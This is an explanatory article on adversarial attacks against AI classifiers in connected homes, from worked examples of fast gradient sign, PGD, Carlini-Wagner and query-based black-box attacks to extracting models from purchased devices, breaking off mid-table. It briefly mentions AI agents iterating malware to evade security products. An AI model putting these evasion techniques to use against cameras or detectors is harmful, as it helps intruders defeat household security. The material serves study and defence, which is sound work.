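# Adversarial attacks on AI in connected homes and how they differ from conventional cyberattacks

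## What is an adversarial example, and where could one matter in a connected home?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system err. An adversarial attack uses such inputs, often without anyone breaking into a computer. In a connected home, software interprets camera images, speech and sensor readings, and then controls lights, heating or locks. An adversarial example there could be a jacket with a printed pattern, a sound or a misleading temperature.

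Two burglars could defeat the same security camera in different ways. The first steals or guesses the camera's password, logs in from somewhere else, and can then watch the rooms or stop the recording. The second walks up the path in a jacket whose pattern stops the camera's software from detecting a person. The camera still takes a clear picture of the second burglar, the password is still secret, and the software runs exactly as its developer wrote it, but it doesn't send an alert.

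Police and security researchers have documented many cases of the first burglar's method. South Korean police arrested four people over the hacking of 120,000 cameras, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025), and The Independent's *More than 120,000 home cameras in South Korea hacked* lists simple passwords among the weaknesses. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) describes someone who took over more than 14,500 surveillance cameras, most of them in Ukraine and Russia, in 35 days. The attacker got into 12,324 of them by guessing passwords, using a list that started with "admin" as both username and password.

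Experiments have tested the second burglar's method. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports a camouflage pattern with an average attack success rate of 86.2% across several person detectors, and also describes tests of clothes made with the pattern at various distances and angles. Because the 86.2% is an average across detectors, it isn't the chance of getting past any particular camera on sale.

### Classifiers, training and the decision boundary

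A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as an image or a sound, to one of several categories. The input is a list of numbers. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, for example, is about 6.2 million numbers, with three brightness values per pixel. The classifier is a long formula that turns those numbers into a label such as "person" or "cat".

A made-up miniature has all the same parts. Suppose a porch sensor reports only two things about whatever is moving: its height *h* in metres and its warmth *w* on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score

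g = 2h + w − 3

and outputs "person" if the score is above zero. An adult who is 1.7 metres tall, with a warmth of 0.5, scores 0.9 and counts as a person. A cat 0.3 metres tall, with a warmth of 0.6, scores −1.8 and doesn't. The numbers 2, 1 and −3 are the model's parameters. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label flips, which here is the straight line 2h + w = 3. An adult who crawls past at a height of 0.6 metres scores −1.3, and the classifier files that adult with the cats.

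To set the parameters of a real classifier, developers collect examples with correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. One common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Once the average loss is low enough and the model does well on examples that were not used in training, the developers deploy it, usually with its parameters fixed.

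Most image and speech classifiers are neural networks, which stack many sums like the one above in layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers. These networks can be very large. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested one with about a billion parameters. The decision boundary of such a network is a surface in a space with as many dimensions as the input has numbers, so no engineer can inspect it for weak spots as they could a line on a sheet of paper.

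A security camera typically runs a detector, which finds and classifies each object in the frame. Detectors are harder to fool than plain classifiers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the attacker has to defeat the classification in many overlapping boxes of different sizes, and that the pattern must still work when the distance, angle and lighting change.

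### What counts as an adversarial example

In the broad sense, an adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Crawling past the porch sensor fits this definition. Much of the research literature uses a narrower sense. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", where a perturbation is the change the attacker makes to an ordinary input.

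"Small" needs a number, and the perturbation budget, written ε, supplies it. The budget is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of size. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one, d a measure of the distance between them and f the classifier, then the attacker wants an x′ with

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ the correct label.

The right measure of distance depends on the material. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used two in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted online later. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, they capped the total change in grey level at 5,000, or about six steps out of 255 per pixel if spread evenly. For PDF files carrying malicious code, they counted the keywords the attacker added. The attacker could only add keywords because removing them tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions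 were almost always enough to get past one common type of classifier.

How a perturbation is chosen matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with perturbations computed for a specific model, using handwritten digits. The computed perturbations made that model get every digit wrong. Random noise roughly sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

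A patterned jacket doesn't fit the narrow definition well, because anyone on the street can see the pattern, and its budget is better stated as the area it may cover. The jacket is still an adversarial example, since a human looking at the same picture would say "person" without hesitation.

Attackers also differ in which error they want. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the model must output one particular wrong label, so the second condition above becomes f(x′) = t for a label t of the attacker's choosing. Szegedy and colleagues gave a striking case of the targeted kind, with a set of unrelated photographs that a network labelled "ostrich" after changes too faint to notice. For a door that opens to familiar faces, an intruder would need a targeted attack to pass as one specific resident, while somebody who only wants to avoid recognition could settle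 for an untargeted one. (Older papers can confuse here: Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call these errors "specific" and "generic", and keep "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular users or samples.)

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes knowledge of the model's structure and parameters. Few burglars have that knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues justify the assumption mainly as a way of testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows at least what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data its developers used.

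The gap between white-box and black-box attacks is also narrower than it sounds. A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, create adversarial examples against it, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on just 100 PDF files, labelled by querying the target, and their attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those made with full knowledge. Research on wearable patterns often relies on transfer too. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes an attacker who designs a patch with complete knowledge of one person detector, then wears it in front of surveillance cameras running detectors the attacker has never examined.

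### Early history

People were fooling classifiers well before neural networks became dominant in image recognition. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter (one that adds up weighted scores, like the porch sensor) while leaving the message readable. Spammers were also misspelling suspicious words, padding messages with innocent ones and, from 2005, hiding the text inside images. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method: treat the attack as an optimisation problem and use the model's own mathematics to find the most damaging change. Biggio and colleagues applied it to several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues applied it to deep networks for image recognition and coined the term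 "adversarial examples". Their paper drew so much attention that many later authors dated the whole field from it, a mistake that Biggio and Roli correct.

### Evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks

The usual reference for terminology is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It describes three main classes of attack on predictive AI, such as classifiers.

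- **Evasion** happens after deployment. The attacker changes the input and leaves the model alone, as with the jacket.
- **Poisoning** happens during training. The attacker corrupts the data or the process from which the model learns. A thermostat that learns a household's habits could learn the wrong ones from false readings.
- **Privacy attacks** extract information, either about the model itself or about the data behind it, such as whether a certain person's recordings were part of the training set.

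Evasion is the main subject from here on because it requires the least from an attacker, who may need only some control over what a sensor picks up. The taxonomy covers generative AI, such as chatbots, separately and adds prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. Prompt injection becomes relevant once a language model controls the home.

NIST released a draft of a new edition, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), on 9 November 2026. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions with some independence, and invited comments until 18 December. The agency now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of the "AI" used in the 2025 edition.

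Vassilev and colleagues exclude conventional attacks on the computers that run AI. Stealing a camera's password is a conventional attack, even if the camera contains a neural network.

Attacks that use AI as a tool are a separate category. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack. AI made the attack faster, but the attacker still relied on credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), has separate headings for securing AI systems and for thwarting attacks that AI enables.

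*IoT-based adversarial attack's effect on cloud data platform services* (Vähäkainu, Lehto and Kariluoto, 2020) blurs this distinction by defining an adversarial attack as one "created using artificial intelligence". That definition would include the February case but exclude the person crawling past the porch sensor. It is more useful to classify attacks by what they deceive, though one incident can still belong to both groups. GAO also describes a laboratory, uncovered in June 2026, where AI agents tested malicious code against security products to find versions that escaped detection. If those products relied on trained classifiers, the agents were carrying out evasion attacks.

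### From the front path to the light switch

Whether a fooled classifier matters depends on what the house does with its output. Vähäkainu and colleagues describe a smart building as a loop in which sensors measure conditions, software (often in the cloud) works out a response, and actuators carry it out. Actuators are devices that act on the home, such as locks, boilers, shutters or fans. With a classifier and an automation rule in the middle, the path has five stages, and the two burglars join it at different points.

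| Stage | Example | Conventional intruder | Adversarial attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical event | A person walks up the path after dark | Can be in another country | **Enters here**, by wearing a pattern or playing a sound |
| Sensor | The camera turns light into pixels | **Can enter here**, by logging in to the camera | Usually leaves it alone |
| Classifier | The detector outputs "person" | **Can enter here**, by disabling or replacing the model | Gets a wrong label from an intact model |
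| Automation rule | "If person after dark, light on and send alert" | **Can enter here**, by editing the rule through a stolen account | Leaves it alone; the rule runs as written |
| Actuator | The porch light switches on | **Can enter here**, by sending the command directly | Leaves it alone; the light obeys the rule |

Two kinds of attack are close to the border between adversarial and conventional attacks. Signal injection exploits a sensor's physics to make it report something false, for example with ultrasound or laser light, so the attacker enters at the second stage without logging in to anything. False data injection also starts at the sensor or just after it, but it requires a conventional break-in to a device or its communications before the attacker can alter the readings, even if those readings then fool a classifier. Vähäkainu and colleagues warn that many household and building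 sensors send their data unencrypted, which makes false data injection easier.

The entry point also affects how well an experiment's results apply to a real house. Many published attacks alter the pixels of a stored image. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that doing this to a live camera would require hacking into it, whereas a patch changes only the object in view. A success rate measured on stored images therefore describes an attacker who already has access to the camera and could often switch it off instead.

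An attacker on the front path can suppress an event, so that the detector outputs nothing, the rule never fires and the light stays off, or fake an event, so that the rule fires when it shouldn't. Vähäkainu and colleagues raise the possibility of an attacker getting into the building by fooling a model, which would require a rule that opens a door based on a classifier's output. Many households have no such rule. If the camera's labels only sort video clips for later viewing, the jacket will only cause the burglar's clip to be misfiled, and a simple contact switch on the door will still set off the alarm.

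## How is an adversarial example computed?

An attacker who has a model's formula can calculate whether to raise or lower each input. The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a linear model like the porch sensor. A linear model with 400 inputs instead of two shows how tiny changes to many inputs can add up.

### A movement detector with 400 inputs

Suppose a camera divides its picture into a grid of 20 by 20 squares and measures how much each square's brightness has just changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those measurements are the 400 inputs, x₁ to x₄₀₀, of a made-up detector that computes the score

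g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀ + b

where b is a constant and w₁ to w₄₀₀ are the weights. Half of the weights are +0.1, for squares where people usually walk. The rest are −0.1, for squares where branches and headlights cause most of the change. The detector turns the score into a probability that somebody is moving,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

and reports movement when p is above 0.5, which happens exactly when g is above zero. When somebody walks up the path, the score comes to 1.5 and p to 0.82, so the detector reports movement.

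Now let an attacker change every input by at most 0.05. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Every change takes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 off the score, and 400 of them take off 2.0. The score falls to −0.5, p falls to 0.38, and the detector reports nothing. (This assumes that no reading is so close to 0 or 1 that it can't move by 0.05.)

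Raising or lowering each square's reading by 0.05 at the toss of a coin has almost no effect. The 400 contributions of 0.005 mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.005 × √400 = 0.1. Flipping the label would take a total fifteen times as large.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the worst-case change moves the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the most each input can change, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n. If the camera used 1,600 squares with weights of the same size, the worst-case change would shift the score by 8.0 and random noise would shift it by about 0.2.

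### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight per input, because the effect of one pixel depends on all the others. An attacker instead uses the gradient of the loss, written ∇L, which is a list with one number per input. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that input rises. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the layers. Developers use the same procedure in training to adjust the parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

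For the movement detector, the loss is −ln p and its slope with respect to input i is −(1 − p)wᵢ, which makes every entry of the gradient either −0.018 or +0.018. An attacker with a budget of ε per input needs only the signs, since the best plan is to spend the whole budget on every input. The altered input is therefore

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where "sign" replaces every positive entry by +1 and every negative one by −1. On the detector this formula reproduces the change worked out above, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.97. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, the attacker takes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the term instead of adding it.

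On a linear model, this method finds the most damaging change possible within the per-input limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε at 0.25 of the brightness range. On a neural network, the method only approximates the most damaging change, but the approximation is often good. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the best-known example, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change with an ε of 0.007, too faint to see, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

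### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of an input. As the attacker moves away, the network's response bends, and a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it later. The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD:

1. Start from the original input x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
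2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project: pull any input that is now more than ε from its original value back to exactly ε, and any value outside the valid range back into it.
5. Repeat from step 2, then perhaps start again from other random points and keep the best result.

If x(k) is the input after k steps and Π stands for the projection, the rule is

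x(k+1) = Π[ x(k) + α · sign(∇L(x(k))) ]

Suppose a reading starts at 0.40, with ε at 0.05 and α at 0.02. Three upward steps would take it to 0.46, so the projection sets it back to 0.45. On the movement detector, PGD does no better than the one-step method because the signs of the gradient never change.

Biggio and colleagues had already used gradient steps with a projection in 2013. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured how much the extra steps matter. They trained a network on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool, then attacked it by changing each pixel of small photographs by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with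 only the one-step method would have overstated its robust accuracy (the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack) by about ten percentage points compared with the twenty-step result.

A search that only increases the loss can also get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss but a larger one might. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, but acknowledge that there could be rare inputs with much higher loss that gradient-based searches don't find.

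On some models, gradients give an attack little useful direction. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two classifiers on the same toy data with two inputs, and both scored 100% on test examples. The classifiers differed only in a setting that controls how far each training example's influence reaches. On one, the attack moved straight to the decision boundary. On the other, attacks from the same starting points drifted away from the boundary or took far more steps, because the score was almost flat between the two classes. A gradient attack may therefore fail only because the classifier's score is flat, and another kind of search may still succeed.

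A classifier's score is more or less arbitrary far from any training example, so an attacker who works from an imperfect copy of the classifier can't trust the copy's score there. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective that rewards resemblance to known harmless examples. With this term, the attacker has to change more of the input, but the result is more likely to work on the real classifier.

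### The smallest change: the Carlini and Wagner attack

The fast gradient sign method and PGD fix the budget and then do as much damage as they can. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and searched for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · m(x + δ)

The first term is the sum of the squared changes, and the second is a penalty for not yet having fooled the model. The constant c sets the balance between them. The penalty is

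m(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) among labels other than t − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. While some other label is ahead of t, m is positive, and it reaches zero when t draws level. The number κ is a safety margin. At κ = 0 the search stops as soon as t has caught up, and a larger κ makes it continue until t leads by that much.

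The movement detector illustrates the effect of c. For the label "no movement" and κ = 0, the penalty equals g while g is positive, and minimising the sum lowers the score by 2c. With c at 0.5, the search ends at a score of 0.5, so the detector still reports movement. With c at 0.75, the score reaches zero and every input has changed by 0.0375. Any larger change flips the label, so the budget of 0.05 in the first example was a third larger than necessary.

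Nobody knows the right c for a real network in advance, so Carlini and Wagner used binary search, trying 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps for each, although most searches had nearly converged after 1,000 steps. They kept pixel values between 0 and 1 without a projection by writing each altered pixel as ½(tanh u + 1) and searching over u. They also rounded the result to whole brightness steps, because their perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them.

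The Carlini and Wagner attack uses raw scores because the slope −(1 − p)wᵢ nearly vanishes when a model is almost certain, as 1 − p is then almost zero. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Against networks with this defence, the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of the images tested.

The fast gradient sign method requires only one gradient computation, so it is preferable for generating thousands of adversarial examples quickly. PGD is the usual choice for measuring robust accuracy under a stated limit on perturbation size. The Carlini and Wagner attack is suited to finding how small a perturbation can be. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* notes that this attack often serves as a tougher test of a defence but requires more computation.

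Whether a change is small depends on how it is measured, and Carlini and Wagner built a version of their attack for each of three measures. The first is the largest change to any single input, which is 0.0375 for the movement detector. The second is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, here 0.75. The third is the number of inputs changed. If each brightness reading can move by 0.5, altering 31 of the 400 squares is enough. A count has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner ran their ordinary attack, froze the inputs that mattered least, and repeated this until they couldn't freeze any more.

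For many household sensors, the natural way to measure an attack's changes is to count the altered readings. A door contact, for example, is either open or closed, so its reading can't change by 0.0375. For inputs like that, Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing the possible change closest to the gradient's direction.

### Attacking a copy: substitutes and transfer

All of this needs the model's parameters. An attacker without them can fall back on a substitute model and transfer.

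In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) computed adversarial examples using only the labels that the target returned. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks for its customers. After 36 hours, they had access to a classifier that was right 94.97% of the time and whose design they couldn't see. Acting as attackers, they then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked the classifier to label them, and trained a small network on the answers. They altered each image slightly in the direction that changed the small network's output fastest, asked the classifier to label the new images, and retrained the network. Each round doubled the collection, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. Altering the digits this way was essential, because networks trained on images of random noise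 learned nothing useful.

The finished substitute classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but most of the adversarial examples computed on it still fooled MetaMind's classifier. The attack only requires the substitute's decision boundary to be roughly where the target's is.

Knowing the target's design may help an attacker more than Papernot and colleagues concluded. They tried nine substitute designs against a target on their own machine and judged that the choice of design had a limited effect. However, adversarial examples from the substitute that copied the target's design worked 75.74% of the time, compared with 43.48% for the worst of the nine.

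Adversarial examples also transfer between quite different kinds of model, though unevenly. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made adversarial images of digits using several kinds of model and tested them on the others. Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, got 47% to 89% of the images wrong, depending on which model was used to make them. A neural network got 1% to 38% wrong. A committee of five different models that voted on the answer got up to 44% wrong, so combining different models was weak protection on its own.

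The same paper describes attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which the companies' services had trained for the researchers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for customers' own data, whereas Google trained Cloud Vision itself on large amounts of its own data. The results therefore show that an attacker can fool a hosted model without seeing inside it, but the researchers didn't test a finished consumer product.

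Substitute attacks succeed less often when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, tested two such attacks on a network that classifies small photographs, using a substitute of the same design as the target. The attacks succeeded 25.3% and 76.1% of the time when any wrong label would do, but only 5.3% and 11.5% of the time when the label was chosen in advance. An intruder who needs a door camera to recognise one specific resident would face the lower success rates, if the results for these photographs also hold for faces.

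### Estimating the gradient from scores

Some systems return a probability with each label, and then the attacker can do without a substitute. The slope for one input follows from two measurements. Raise the input by a small amount h and note the loss, lower it by h and note the loss again, then divide the difference by the distance between the two points:

slope for input i ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

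Here eᵢ means "change input i only". Each input needs its own two queries, so one complete gradient for the movement detector takes 2 × 400 = 800. A one-sided version compares every raised input with a single shared measurement of the original and needs only 401 queries, but it is less accurate. An attack may need hundreds of gradients, and each gradient takes more queries as the number of values in the image grows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives 120,001 one-sided queries or 240,000 two-sided ones for an image with 120,000 values. For Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, Chen and colleagues put a single two-sided gradient at 536,406 queries.

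The attack reduces the computation it needs in several ways. It updates 128 input values at a time instead of waiting for a complete gradient. It also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the whole picture, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. If the coarse version fails, the attack refines the grid and concentrates on the regions that have mattered so far. In one test, chosen to be hard, the attack had to make the network classify a bagel as a grand piano. It first succeeded at step 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries.

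Another saving is to nudge all the inputs at once. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the usual estimate: pick a random direction u, take a small step μ along it, and compute

[ L(x + μu) − L(x) ] / μ · u

A single estimate of this kind is very rough, but the average over many directions approaches the true gradient. On the movement detector, using 100 random directions takes 101 queries and gets the sign right for about 69% of the inputs. Changing every input by 0.05 according to these estimated signs lowers the score by about 0.8 instead of 2.0, which isn't enough to cross the boundary. Changing every input by 0.1 gives an expected drop of about 1.5, which brings the score right to the boundary. The attacker can thus use fewer queries by making a larger and more visible change.

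Some attacks don't use gradients at all. The Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if the loss moves in the attacker's favour, and otherwise tries another. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that the attack needs few queries and can break defences that hide the gradient.

These results assume finer control over the input than a household attacker may have. Chen and colleagues changed brightness by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004. Rounded outputs can also hide the effect of a small change. If an app displayed the movement detector's probability as a whole percentage, changing a single square by 0.05 would rarely change the number on the screen.

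### When only the decision is visible

A home camera's owner usually sees only an alert or no alert. That is enough for an attack, because the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and make it more like the original while keeping the wrong label.

The Boundary Attack does this by trial and error. It takes a random step that brings the picture closer to the original, keeps the step if the label is still wrong, and discards it otherwise. The discarded steps are wasted queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a use for them. Their method repeats three operations:

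- **Find the boundary.** The attacker blends the wrongly labelled picture with the original and halves the interval again and again until the blend sits just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.
- **Estimate a direction.** From there the attacker tries a batch of small random nudges, 100 in the first round and more later. Nudges that keep the label wrong count as +1 and the others as −1, and the weighted average points roughly away from the boundary.
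- **Jump.** The attacker takes a large step in that direction and halves it until the label is wrong again. The picture is now further inside the wrong region, and the next search for the boundary ends closer to the original.

Each answer gives the attacker only one bit of information, but with enough queries the attack can find perturbations about as small as those of white-box attacks, which have full knowledge of the model. On small photographs, targeted versions of HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to do this.

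### How many queries an attack needs

| Attack | Attacker sees | Target | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, Papernot and colleagues, February 2016 | Label | MetaMind digit classifier | About 6,400 in total | 78.72%, changes up to 0.3 of the brightness range |
| Substitute, Papernot and colleagues, May 2016 | Label | Models hosted by Amazon and Google | 800 in total for each | 96.19% (Amazon), 88.94% (Google) |
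| Gradient estimation, Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Probabilities | Inception-v3 | Up to about 384,000 per image | 88.9%, any wrong label |
| Boundary Attack, as Chen and colleagues measured it in 2019 | Label | Network for small photographs | 20,000 per image | About 70% within 8/255 |
| HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues, 2019 | Label | Network for small photographs | 1,000 per image | About 70% within 8/255 |
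| HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues, 2019 | Label | Network for larger photographs | 1,000 per image | About 50% within 16/255 |

The success rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the MetaMind attack could change each pixel by up to 77 brightness steps out of 255, against 8 or 16 for HopSkipJump, and digits are a much easier subject than photographs. The query counts aren't directly comparable either. An attacker who uses a substitute queries the target only to build it, and can then make any number of adversarial examples without contacting the target again, while the other methods need new queries for every image.

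A specific wrong label is harder to produce here too. After 20,000 HopSkipJump queries on the larger photographs, half of the untargeted attacks had reduced the largest pixel change to 0.7% of the brightness range or less. For targeted attacks, the figure was 9.1%.

Black-box attacks now need fewer queries than they did in the early work. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues reported that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. The work they cite for this figure uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the target's outputs so far and uses it to choose the next query.

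The number of queries needed helps determine whether an attack on an online service is practical. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about half a minute, and 384,000 take about three and a half hours. They add that a provider could treat many nearly identical pictures as fraud and filter them out.

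### What buying the same device gives an attacker

An attacker can often see what make of camera is on a front door and buy another one. If the classifier runs inside the device, the attacker can test it at home for as long as they like. The victim's camera records none of the failed attempts, and no provider is involved who might notice many similar pictures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues made the same point about apps and programs that classify images, since users can submit any picture and see the result.

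The trials may still be slow. Suppose the buyer can only hold pictures up to the lens, and each trial takes ten seconds. A HopSkipJump attack with 1,000 queries would take under three hours, and one with 384,000 queries would take 44 days without a break. Trials through a lens are also noisy, because the light and the sensor vary slightly between trials, which can hide the effect of a small change to the picture. A buyer who can feed image files straight into the classifier avoids both problems. Alternatively, they can use the device to label a few thousand pictures and train a substitute on them.

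An attacker gains more by obtaining the model itself. A classifier that runs on a device stores its parameters there, and a firmware update or the companion app may also contain copies. A buyer who can read the memory chip or unpack the update file may be able to recover the whole network. The attacker then has a white box instead of a black box, and can compute exact gradients on an ordinary computer and use PGD or the Carlini and Wagner attack without any queries. If the parameters stay encrypted but the files show which standard network the manufacturer started from, the attacker can still build a substitute of the same design, which was the most successful kind in the MetaMind researchers' comparison.

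Manufacturers can make this harder by encrypting the model, locking the chip or running the classifier on their own servers. If the classifier runs on a server, an attacker who buys the device gets only an account, and the company can limit, log and block the trials. Small devices also often store parameters as rounded whole numbers to save memory. The attacker then has to convert them back before computing gradients, which adds work but is not much of an obstacle.

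An attacker may well need a software exploit to extract the model from a camera they own, but the exploit runs on that camera, and the victim's camera receives only light.

A perturbation that works on the bought device can still fail on the victim's. The two may have different software versions or sensitivity settings, and a system that recognises familiar faces has learned different ones in each house. The scene also differs. The attacker can't compute a perturbation for a particular frame, because the frame doesn't exist until they are standing in front of the camera, so they need one pattern that works on most frames. Vassilev and colleagues describe such universal perturbations, which researchers compute over a set of images instead of a single one. These perturbations fool a classifier on most pictures and carry over between network designs. A printed version would also have to keep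 working as distance, angle and lighting change.

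## Why do accurate classifiers have adversarial examples?

Accuracy measures how often a classifier is right on ordinary inputs, which are a tiny share of the pictures or sounds it could receive. A classifier can therefore be right on almost every test input and still misclassify very similar versions of most of them. Researchers have offered several explanations since 2013, and new ones were still appearing in 2026.

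### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. Developers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so the effects of many tiny input changes add up, much as they do in the 400-input movement detector. Many researchers had initially suspected that the networks were too irregular, with wrong answers scattered finely among right ones.

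Their evidence came from networks that read handwritten digits. Wrong labels filled long, continuous stretches along the direction of the attack, rather than the isolated pockets the older view predicted. They also tested a simple linear model on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This agreement would be expected if the two had learned similar weights, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

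*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear account. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders. If the linear account were strictly true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out strict linearity, although small effects can still add up across many regions if the slopes mostly agree. The linear account also doesn't explain why training gives weight to so many faint patterns.

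### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use faint patterns in the data because these help them classify correctly. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so it learns any pattern that predicts them, whether or not people can see it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from an input. Let y be +1 for "person" and −1 for "no person", and let f(x) be the value of the feature for input x. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker alters every input, within a set limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

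Suppose some faint texture in a camera's pictures measures +0.01 on average when a person is present and −0.01 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A classifier using only this texture would be right about 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.02 would make the classifier wrong about 98% of the time, and nobody looking at the picture would notice the change.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures with deliberately wrong labels:

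1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training picture they picked a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule that turned every cat into a "deer" and every dog into a "frog".
3. They used PGD to compute a perturbation that made the network output the new label. Spread evenly, the change came to about two brightness steps out of 255 for each value in the picture.
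4. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered pictures with their new labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They did the same with larger photographs of animals in nine groups.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
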